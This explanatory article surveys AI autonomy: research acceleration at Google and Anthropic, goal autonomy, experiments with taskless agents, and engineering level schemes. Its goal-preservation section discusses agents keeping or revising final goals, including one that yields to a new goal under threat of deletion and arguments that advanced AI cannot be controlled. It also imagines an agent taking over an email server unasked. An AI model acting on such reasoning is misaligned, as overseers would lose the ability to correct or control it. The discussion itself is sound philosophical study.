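Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts. According to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an internal index built from 92 tests. The article also reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April.

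The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30% was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but a few months of data could easily fail to reveal a real speed-up of this size. The finding therefore counts against a large acceleration at Google more than against a modest one, and a 30% increase is not far from the factor of 1.4 that METR found across all developers. The Argon model itself scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

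Google's leaders sounded more confident than its report. In the same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next version. According to the same Russian-language article, the head of Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement wrote on X that the model was built into its own evolution, and gave the example of a training team that asks for an Argon usage quota instead of more chips. Both may have been counting any help from AI, whereas the report was about whether research as a whole had sped up. Measuring the index again would provide better evidence than either remark.

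### Faster research and self-directed development

If AI doubled the speed of a company's researchers, people would still choose what to study, judge the results and decide which model to release, so even a large speed-up would not show that AI was directing its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from using AI as a research assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

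To reach AL5, an AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person. Anthropic has some evidence of progress on deciding what to do. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But a person had already chosen the project. METR tested whether agents could find their own improvements in the public contest to train a small model faster. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

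Some people expect the remaining steps soon. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin in 3 to 12 months. thezvi writes that what he calls a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts it possibly less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that assessment. thezvi's extrapolation assumes that the work people still do will be as easy to hand over as the work AI has already taken on. That could well be wrong, because AI took on the easily checked work first.

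Full recursive self-improvement would also satisfy the fifth test only in a particular sense. A model that designed its successor would not itself have learned anything, since its own weights would stay the same. The improvement would be in the line of models, or in the company's whole system of models, agents and computers. That larger system could be said to learn from experience, though at present people still decide which results the next model trains on.

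## Who sets the goals

AI agents of late 2026 can invent tasks for themselves for hours, but people have nearly always chosen the broader purpose those tasks serve. They therefore do poorly on the sixth test of full autonomy, setting one's own goals. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could pass it. Some hold that a machine's goals always belong to the people who built it, while others expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to reconsider whatever goal it was given.

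### From choosing means to choosing a purpose

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running. The agent could have four degrees of control over its goals:

| What the agent chooses | What it might do | What other people have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Restart a crashed server, or move the site to another one | The steps of the job and the result of each |
| Subgoals | Decide that a repair first requires a second copy of the customer database, and make one | The job of repairing the site |
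| New tasks under a standing purpose | Notice on a quiet day that the site's address expires in two months, and renew it | The purpose of keeping the site running |
| The final purpose | Conclude that the site is not worth running, and work on something else | Nothing |

A subgoal serves a job already under way, whereas a new task is one the agent starts when nobody has asked for anything. Coding agents routinely choose means and subgoals. Luna, the agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, also chose many of its own tasks, but Andon Labs had decided to open the shop. An agent that makes these choices may still need permission to act on them. For example, the company could require approval before the agent spends money on renewing the address.

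It can be hard to tell a new task from a new purpose. Suppose an agent running a company's website shuts it down because nobody visits it any more. The agent has abandoned its purpose if that purpose was to keep the site running, but not if it was to serve the company and the agent found that the site no longer helped. An agent has revised its final purpose only if no broader purpose explains the change.

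Castelfranchi's distinction between executive and goal autonomy goes back to his *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), which called goal autonomy "motivational autonomy". In a commentary in Duch, Tan and Franklin's *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), he describes goal autonomy as being guided by one's own internal motives. A system without it executes orders, with some freedom over timing and means. An agent therefore exercises executive autonomy when it chooses means and subgoals, and goal autonomy when it revises its final purpose. Choosing new tasks falls in between, because the agent originates the task but does it to serve a purpose that someone else supplied.

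An agent can have goal autonomy and still be unselfish and obedient. Castelfranchi points out that an agent can adopt another's goal for its own reasons, and cites Adam Smith's baker, who provides people's dinner to make a living. A human administrator who keeps the website running for a salary has adopted the company's goal in this way, and could resign. The question for an AI agent is whether it has any comparable motive for doing what it is told.

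### The ISO definition

Most engineering definitions require only executive autonomy. The main exception is the ISO/IEC international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The standard calls a system "heteronomous" if it operates under such constraints, and automated if it merely works without human intervention under specified conditions.

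By this definition, a robotaxi is automated but not autonomous, because it can choose a route and avoid a cyclist but cannot decide to deliver parcels instead of passengers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists the standard's levels of automation. One of them is "full automation", where a system performs its entire mission without outside intervention, though somebody else may have chosen that mission.

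A system can meet the definition by entering a new domain of use, even if its goal stays the same. If the website agent took over the company's email server without being asked, and nobody controlled or oversaw the change, it would arguably qualify while still pursuing the company's interests.

According to *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007), the computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno held that autonomous agents generate their goals from their own motivations. They treated autonomy as all-or-nothing, so their scheme has no clear place for an agent that invents tasks under someone else's purpose.

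bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, points out that the ISO definition contradicts several others. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous if it achieves a predetermined goal by itself, and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology refers to goals that an operator or another system assigns. bidt also asks how a machine's own goal would relate to people's reasons for building the machine. This may explain why so few products even come close to the ISO definition. A company that pays for an agent to maintain its website has little use for one that may take up something else.

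### Where a model's goals come from

A current model's goals have three main sources. Training gives it general tendencies, such as following instructions, finishing what it starts and refusing certain requests. The developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before any user message. Finally, the user makes a request.

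All three affect the website agent. The user's request supplies the purpose, and the system prompt might add that the agent must never delete customer data. Training influences how the model interprets both, and what it does when neither covers the situation. For instance, if the site is up but takes a minute to load, the request to keep it "running" doesn't make clear whether the agent should act.

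People can also acquire new final goals when a means becomes an end, as when someone takes up running for their health and comes to value running for its own sake. Castelfranchi lists this as one way agents learn goals. An AI agent whose weights stay fixed has less opportunity to change in this way, but something similar could happen through its notes. If it once wrote "keep the disk less than half full", it might keep deleting files long after the company had bought a bigger disk.

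### Agents with no assigned task

Two experiments tested what agents do without a request from a user. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models from four companies, running each model three times. A program restarted the agent after every response, for ten cycles. The system prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally replied only when contacted.

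In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. In one, OpenAI's o3 designed a variant of an algorithm based on ants' scent trails, adding a negative scent to mark paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run code, so it worked through the program step by step and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on its own behaviour. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes instead. In the remaining seven runs, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

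In every run, GPT-5 and o3 produced projects and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. The models had the same instructions, so the differences probably come from their training, as Szeider suggests. But he ran each model only three times, and he set the models to choose words with little randomness, which tends to make repeated runs more alike.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. These agents could do little except write notes and messages, so this is weak evidence about less restricted agents. The prompt also described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", so an agent that explored was partly following instructions.

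The second experiment gave agents much more to do. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. A program started a new session every hour with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The island reset each hour, but the agent kept its notes. An instruction file described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning, but named no task.

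The agents stacked cubes, climbed hills and invented games. One set up cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Another made a different picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. A third recorded 50 cycles of juggling, then checked the timings and found them too short for real catches. It cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules. Some agents spent time doing nothing, replying with a single dot each time they were prompted to continue.

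Some of what the agents learned was useful. Six agents discovered that throwing a cube in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers had not known. Cloos and colleagues later gave agents an hour to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point. Agents with notes from their 30 hours placed 10.3 objects on average, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes.

These agents clearly chose new tasks, and the juggler even revised the standard for one of its tasks. But that task was a game it had made up, and it did not revise the purpose set in its instruction file, which was to explore and learn. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that file and with a shorter system prompt. This removed one source of the agents' purpose, but the effects of training remained. Removing those too would leave no capable agent to study.

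The hourly schedule replaced the person who would otherwise have started each session, but it did not give the agents goals either. The agents came closer to the ISO definition than a robotaxi does, because they changed their immediate goals many times without anyone intervening. Whether they met the definition depends on how one reads "without oversight", since the researchers had isolated them from the internet and recorded everything they did.

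*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks in a separate step, and acknowledges the same limit. The agent only appears to choose its goals freely, because its implementation or system prompt always constrains them, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that open-ended exploration requires an agent to come up with its own topics of investigation. Researchers often use "exploration" more loosely, including for methods that search through many lines of reasoning. Such a search may find a surprising answer, but usually to a question that someone else asked.

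### Kant's standard

Changing its goal without outside help is not enough to make a system self-ruling. A thermostat that picks a new target temperature at random every hour does this, and so might meet the ISO definition, but it has no reason to prefer one temperature to another.

Sanchis built some randomness into a software agent that travelled between computers and collected the names of logged-in users. A fixed rule first determined how the agent would travel, and a random step could then keep that choice, replace it or end the run. He argued that the agent would be a simple program without randomness, and too chaotic to count as autonomous if it acted only at random. Randomness may make an agent harder to command, but it does not help the agent decide what is worth doing.

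Kant's standard is stricter. It requires a person to impose the moral law on themselves, which means acting on a principle because reason supports it, not because of a threat or an appetite. By this standard, neither the random thermostat nor a person who follows every whim is autonomous, even if nobody interferes with them.

In *Normgiving Technology?*, Gransche argues that autonomous people choose to submit to laws they give themselves, whereas machines always remain under laws from outside. He therefore regards the "autonomy" of machines as a metaphor.

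Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, focuses on the ability to reflect on, evaluate and act on reasons. She adds the social requirement that autonomous people can demand justifications from one another and hold one another responsible. In her view, AI systems do not take part in this practice, because they do not recognise themselves or others as participants.

If the company asks its website agent why it moved the site to another server, the agent can give a reason. If someone then shows the reason was bad, the agent may move the site back. This looks like acting on reasons, at least when the agent is choosing how to pursue a goal. Battaglia could reply that producing a justification is not the same as taking responsibility for it. The agent's outputs alone may not settle this disagreement, because the two sides could agree on everything the agent does.

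### Can a trained goal be a system's own?

One argument against goal autonomy in machines is that a system's goals are its own only if they originate with the system. Developers give a model its goals through training, so on this view the goals belong to the developers.

One reply is that people's goals come from outside too. Evolution gave them a taste for sugar and a fear of falling, and their upbringing shaped what they admire. Nobody chose the values that guided their first choices. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, then no human being has goals of their own, which most people who make the argument would not accept.

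A defender can answer that people can reflect on the goals they receive and decide whether to keep them. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One wants to be rid of it and the other is happy to have it, so only the second endorses the desire that moves him. Similarly, a woman who examines the religion she grew up in and decides to stay has made it her own in a way she had not as a child.

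A model can also write an evaluation of its goals. If asked whether the website is worth running, the agent might list good reasons for and against. Its standards come from its training, much as a person's come partly from her upbringing, so their origin does not distinguish the agent from a person.

A more serious difference is that a developer can train a model to endorse its goals. A model trained both to follow instructions and to approve of following them would automatically pass the endorsement test, as would a prisoner brainwashed into loving captivity. Parents also hope their children will approve of the values they were taught. But a developer has far more control over what a model learns from than parents have over what their children learn from, because children meet friends, teachers and books their parents did not choose.

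Endorsement also has to affect what the agent does. If the agent concluded that the website was worthless but kept maintaining it, its conclusion would not govern its behaviour. Even if it stopped for a day, the next session would begin with the same weights and instructions. It could record its conclusion in its notes, but the company could delete them.

These problems come from how companies build and control current models, and do not rule out a machine having its own goals. If a system tested its values against varied experience, kept its conclusions and acted on them, its goals would be its own in much the same sense as a person's are. Some researchers would still object that a machine has no purposes of its own unless it has to maintain itself to keep existing.

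### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

An agent that could change its final goal might still have good reason not to. The usual argument, defended by philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, is that an agent judges every action by its current final goal, including changing that goal.

Let U measure how well an outcome satisfies the agent's current goal, and V how well it satisfies a proposed new one. If the agent keeps its goal, its later actions will aim at U, and if it switches, they will aim at V. It should therefore normally expect that

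E[U | keep U] > E[U | switch to V]

where E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The agent compares the two options by U, because U is the only measure it has before the switch.

For the website agent, U might be the share of the year that the site is up. If the agent keeps this goal, it expects the site to be up 99.9% of the time. If it switched to saving electricity, it would turn the servers off for eight hours every night, and the site would be up about 67% of the time. The change therefore scores worse on the agent's current goal, however much electricity it would save.

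The argument gives an agent a strong reason to preserve its goal, but not in every situation. Suppose the company will delete the agent if it refuses the new goal, and the site would stay down all year without the agent. The agent would accept the new goal, because 67% is better than nothing.

Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) calls this the finality argument and rejects it. Totschnig grants that people who change their lives do not refute it, since its defenders can reply that people never had a single well-defined final goal. His main objection is that an agent's goal depends in two ways on its understanding of the world.

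Learning can change what a goal means to an agent. An agent told to make as many paper clips as possible might have to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip. An agent told to keep a website running might learn enough about shops to decide that a site isn't "running" if customers cannot pay. Totschnig thinks that such reinterpretation amounts to full autonomy for all practical purposes. This seems too generous, because an employee who works out what her boss meant has not replaced her boss's purpose. But an agent's behaviour can still change when the wording of its goal stays the same.

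Learning can also change whether an agent considers its goal valid. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal has force only because it serves some value. If its goal concerned a website, for example, it would ask what value the website serves and drop the goal if it found none. He considers this argument incontrovertible.

Bostrom could reply that an agent can see no justification for a goal and still be motivated to pursue it. People who know that evolution explains their taste for sugar still want dessert. Totschnig must also assume that a general AI would act on its judgments about which goals are valid, not just be able to make them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such judgments motivate by themselves, so his argument is less secure than he suggests.

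Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, criticises the finality argument on more practical grounds. An agent cannot have a perfect model of the world, so it may take an action without foreseeing that this will change its goal. Limits on time and memory may also lead it to pick a good enough action instead of searching for the best one. These limitations make goal changes more likely, but an agent that changes its goal by accident is no more self-governing than the random thermostat.

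Dennis also doubts that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An agent with the fixed purpose of serving humanity might make paper clips until there were enough, then turn to something more useful. Many people would call it fully autonomous. It would still be choosing tasks under a fixed purpose, but with a purpose that broad, it might rarely behave differently from an agent that could change its final goal.

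Totschnig thinks people cannot expect to control an AI with human-level or greater intelligence, because it will work out its own values. Dennis thinks an AI might be both fully autonomous and friendly if people could specify their values accurately and build them in permanently. Dennis's view depends on counting an agent as autonomous when others have fixed its values, which Totschnig's definition seems to rule out.

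Neither argument fits current agents very well, because developers do not usually give them an explicit U to maximise. The website agent's purpose comes partly from a few lines of text in its input and partly from tendencies it acquired in training. The company can rewrite those lines at any time, and the agent will normally work toward the new purpose from its next session.

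## Level schemes for vehicles, robots and AI agents

Engineers usually describe a machine's autonomy with a numbered level instead of separate tests. Most of these levels measure how much of a task people still do or supervise, so they mainly concern the first two tests of full autonomy (acting without help and running unsupervised). The schemes differ in what counts as a higher level, so the same coding agent ranks below a thermostat on one scheme and above it on another.

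### Who decides and who is told

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. In the 1970s nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how to divide the work between a person and a computer. Their scale has ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, roughly as follows:

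| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
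| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

If an underwater vehicle has to pick up a lost instrument, its computer suggests how to grip it at level 4. At level 5 the computer closes the gripper once the operator agrees, and at level 7 it picks up the instrument and then reports doing so.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Up to level 4, each step gives the computer a larger part in choosing what to do. Levels 5 and 6 concern the person's consent. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, so a computer at level 9 may do the same work as one at level 7. In the 1978 wording of level 10, the computer also decides whether the job should be done, which is the closest the scale comes to the sixth test, setting one's own goals.

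A single number also describes a machine poorly when it does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a job into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. One of their examples, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, was highly automated in the first three functions, but people kept complete control over carrying out the decision. A single level for the whole system would have hidden either how much the computer did or that it could not fire alone.

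The same split occurs in coding agents. According to *Claude Code*, the AI Agent Index's profile of the product at the end of 2025, the agent needed permission by default to edit files or run commands, but not to read files in the folder where it started. It was at a high level for acquiring information and at level 5 for acting on it.

### The six driving levels

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, publishes the most widely used scheme for cars in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard divides the parts of driving between the person and the car, and ties each level to the operating conditions the driving feature was designed for, such as road types, speeds and weather.

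| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backup if something goes wrong | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Car does one of the two | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2: Partial | Car | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | Car | Car | Person, when the car requests it | Limited |
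| 4: High | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5: Full | Car | Car | Car | Anywhere a human driver could manage |

Each step up from Level 1 to Level 4 gives the car another part of the driving. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 only removes the limits on where and when it can drive.

A level therefore means little without its operating conditions. A shuttle that drives itself at walking pace along one campus road can be Level 4, as can a robotaxi that covers a whole city. Both rank above a Level 3 car that can drive itself on every motorway in a country, even though the shuttle might not be able to handle a roundabout. The levels also apply to the feature in use, not to the whole car. A driver may use a Level 2 feature on the motorway and then drive through town at Level 0.

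SAE International's 2021 revision of its driving automation levels clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support (*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). The standard distinguishes remote assistance, such as advice from a robotaxi help centre, from remote driving, in which a person does some or all of the driving in real time. Remote assistance does not lower a car's level, so a robotaxi that calls its help centre every few minutes and one that never calls could both be Level 4.

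SAE calls its top level "full driving automation", not "full autonomy", because its standard lists "autonomous" among the terms engineers should avoid. One reason, according to the SAE magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), is that the word could suggest that a car governs itself, when even the most advanced car follows its programming and its user's commands. The other reason is that the word doesn't make clear whether a vehicle depends on communication with anyone outside it. The standard calls a system with that dependence cooperative instead of autonomous. By that rule, a robotaxi that cannot finish some journeys without its help centre would be cooperative, though it would still be Level 4.

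### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on what is left for the user to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the request, and may be another AI agent.

To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent at all five levels. Its model, tools and surroundings stay the same, as does the user's request for research on the use of generative AI in the United States.

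| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
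| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but cannot redirect it. |

An agent can therefore move up the scale without becoming more capable. If its developer removed every control except the off switch, the agent would move to L5, even if it then got stuck more often. Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, and accept that a weak agent can be rated at a high level on simple tasks and a strong agent at a low level.

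Their proposed way of measuring the levels makes this separation harder to maintain. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. An agent designed to run alone could therefore be placed below L5 because it wasn't good enough to pass the first round. The procedure measures ability and design together, though it might still be useful for deciding how much help to have on hand.

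Other schemes for agents base their levels on the instructions instead. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a stage at which a programmer hands over a bounded task, with a clear goal and completion criteria, and stays nearby. At the next level, the programmer sets a condition, such as making a web page respond in under a second, and the agent keeps planning, acting and testing until it meets the condition. The agent has to work out more of the method itself at this level, but the programmer still chooses the goal.

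### Ratings of 30 products

The largest set of ratings on the user-role scale comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The results, which the AI Agent Index also publishes on its own website, depend strongly on the type of product:

| Type of product | Number | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
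| Chat agents | 12 | L1–L3 |
| Browser agents, which operate websites or whole devices | 5 | L4–L5 |
| Enterprise agents, which automate business processes | 13 | L1–L2 while people set them up, L3–L5 in use |

Most products operate at a range of levels. The same chat product may answer an ordinary question at L1 and run a long research job at L3 or above. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which work with customer records, are at L1 to L3 while an employee designs them by filling in templates. Once deployed, they can start when a record changes and then run in the background at L5 without approval.

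ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code count as chat agents, but their ratings, L2–L4 and L1–L4 respectively, extend above the usual limit for that type.

Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, has one of the highest ratings, L4–L5, because once a user had given it a task, it carried on by itself and the user had little opportunity to steer it. The rating is evidence of how its developer designed it. It doesn't measure how often Comet succeeded, and Staufer and colleagues found no published benchmark results for the agent.

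According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the raters used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not run experiments. Developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The ratings therefore describe how the products were supposed to work. They also don't show how autonomous AI products are in general, because the index included only products capable of at least L2. The ratings are now nearly a year old and may be out of date, since a product's default settings can change overnight.

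### Schemes with several axes

A scale based only on human involvement gives odd results when tasks differ in difficulty. A robot that follows a painted line down an empty corridor needs no help, while one that searches a collapsed building may need an operator's advice every few minutes. The line follower ranks higher on this scale, although most people would probably call the search robot more capable of acting on its own.

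ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) deals with this with three axes. A working group organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing it in 2003. The first axis is human independence, which includes how often an operator has to step in and how much work this takes. The second is mission complexity, such as the number of subtasks and the decisions they require. The third is environmental complexity, such as terrain, obstacles and weather. The line follower scores high on the first axis and very low on the other two, while the search robot does the opposite. A step up can therefore mean less operator help, a more complex mission or a more complex environment.

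Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed a similar approach for AI agents in 2025. They profile each system on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. A robotaxi would have high autonomy and low generality, since it can do little except drive. A chatbot with no tools would have low autonomy and fairly high generality. INSYTE, a framework for classifying systems from traditional AI to AI agents, also produces a profile instead of a single rank.

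Like Parasuraman and colleagues, Sifakis divides autonomy by function in *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization*, but his list is different. His five functions are perceiving the environment, building a model of it, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting through learning and reasoning. A system may perform each function alone or with human help, and it is fully autonomous if it performs all five alone. On this account, a thermostat isn't autonomous at all, because it follows a fixed rule toward fixed goals and its readings need no interpretation.

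Sifakis illustrates his account with SAE's driving levels and treats Level 5 as full autonomy. The two match only roughly, because SAE doesn't require a Level 5 car to learn anything. "Choosing among goals" in his scheme also covers less of the sixth test than the phrase may suggest. A football robot can switch from defending to attacking when the situation changes, but someone else chose its overall goal of winning.

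### One coding agent on three schemes

Suppose the owner of the online shop uses Claude Code to find out why some customers pay twice. She could approve every command herself, or use auto mode, in which a separate program checks them. ALFUS was designed for physical machines, so scoring this example with it is only an analogy.

| Scheme | She approves every command | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | 5 | 7 |
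| Five user roles | L1 or L2 | L4 |
| ALFUS: human independence | Low | High |
| ALFUS: mission complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| ALFUS: environmental complexity | Low | Low |

Auto mode raises the agent from 5 to 7 on the ten-level scale, because the agent now acts first and then shows the owner what it has done. The same change moves it from near the bottom of the user-role scale to the second-highest level. Feng and colleagues give even a very capable agent a low level if it must consult its user before each action. Only one of the three ALFUS scores changes, because removing command approval doesn't make the bug harder to find.

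The agent's position relative to other machines also changes from scale to scale. A thermostat switches the heating on and off and shows what it is doing only to someone who looks at the display. This puts it at level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, above the coding agent in auto mode. On the user-role scale, the coding agent ranks below Comet, which reaches L5. But on ALFUS it is well ahead of the thermostat in mission complexity, since finding a fault in a payment system takes many more decisions than keeping a room at 20 degrees.

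Some of these placements are debatable. For example, an old and badly documented program might count as a difficult environment, which would raise the agent's third ALFUS score. But no reasonable adjustment would make the three schemes agree, because a better model could raise the agent's score for mission complexity without changing its level on either of the other two scales. Anthropic also found that users differ greatly in how closely they supervise the product, so it doesn't have a fixed level in practice.

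### The tests that levels leave out

None of these schemes covers all six tests of full autonomy, and most cover only two.

| Scheme | Tests it covers, at least in part | Tests it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, with or without the four functions | Acting without help, running unsupervised | Supply, maintenance, learning, own goals |
| Driving levels | The same two, for driving only | Supply, maintenance, learning, own goals |
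| User roles | The same two | Supply, maintenance, learning, own goals |
| ALFUS | The same two, adjusted for difficulty | Supply, maintenance, learning, own goals |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles | The same two, plus the range and complexity of tasks | Supply, maintenance, learning, own goals |
| Sifakis's five functions | The same two, plus learning and choosing among given goals | Supply, maintenance, final goals |

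No row covers energy or self-maintenance. EcoBot-II's ability to make electricity from flies does not raise its level on any of these schemes. A car could be Level 5 and still need people to charge it, clean its sensors and change its tyres. SAE comes closest to the maintenance test at Levels 4 and 5, where the car has to bring itself to a safe stop after a serious fault but does not have to repair it.

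The omission probably comes from the schemes' purpose. Most were designed to divide a job between a machine and its operator, who usually doesn't do maintenance such as changing the tyres. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found the same pattern across industries when it looked for a scheme suitable for construction machines. Every classification it reviewed ran from human participation to no human involvement, according to its *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework V1.1a*.

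### Where levels are useful

Within one domain, a level can specify who is responsible for what. Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry in front of a self-driving car on a motorway. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching and has to react. At Level 3, the car has to react, and the driver may be reading but must take over if the car requests it. At Level 4, the driver may be asleep. Drivers can learn what to do from a single number, and lawmakers and insurers can attach duties to it, although the level does not decide who is legally liable.

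*A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation*, a 2019 paper partly about ships, defines autonomy by who is responsible rather than by what the machine can do.

Feng and colleagues suggest a comparable use for AI agents. An independent body would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it. Certificates could also help people who combine agents from different developers. If every agent in a group were at L1, for example, they would all wait for somebody to assign them work.

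These uses depend on everyone knowing which scheme a number belongs to. Nobody in a Level 4 car has to be ready to help with the driving, but the user of an L4 agent has to be available because the agent will stop when it needs a password or an approval, or meets a problem it cannot solve. In this respect, the agent is more like a Level 3 car. A buyer who assumed that the two schemes defined level 4 the same way might leave the agent running overnight and find that it had stopped to wait for a password.

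## Why the dimensions do not reduce to one number

Having every engineer adopt the same level scheme would not settle whether a coding agent is more autonomous than EcoBot-II, the robot that ran on dead flies. The agent is better at completing tasks, but the robot is better at supplying itself with energy. Combining these abilities into one number requires deciding how much each counts, and reasonable people could choose weights that rank the two machines in opposite orders.

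### When one system is clearly ahead

Suppose each system gets a score on each dimension of autonomy. One system is clearly more autonomous than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked.

Upgrades often pass this test. When the Perseverance rover got software for finding its own position at the end of a drive, it could travel farther without human help. Its power supply and the source of its goals stayed the same, so the upgrade clearly made the rover more autonomous.

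With two different kinds of machine, usually neither scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of two systems led on all n dimensions would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in four for three dimensions and one in 32 for the six tests of full autonomy. Real scores often tie, since most machines score zero for setting their own goals, and ties make it more likely that one system does at least as well on every dimension. But a machine built to be good at one thing is often poor at another, which makes it less likely.

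Ranking the remaining pairs requires deciding how much each dimension matters. The table shows illustrative scores from 0 to 4 for the coding agent and EcoBot-II, with totals under two sets of weights.

| | Tasks | Energy | Goals | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| EcoBot-II | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

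The coding agent wins easily when tasks get the most weight, and loses just as clearly when energy does. Subtracting the robot's total from the agent's gives

3w_task − 3w_energy + w_goal

where each w is the weight of a dimension. The agent therefore leads whenever the weight for energy is less than the weight for tasks plus a third of the weight for goals. If goals keep a weight of 0.2, the order changes when the weight for energy passes about 0.43. Someone who needs a program debugged would choose a lower weight than that, and someone who needs a thermometer to work far from any socket might choose a higher one.

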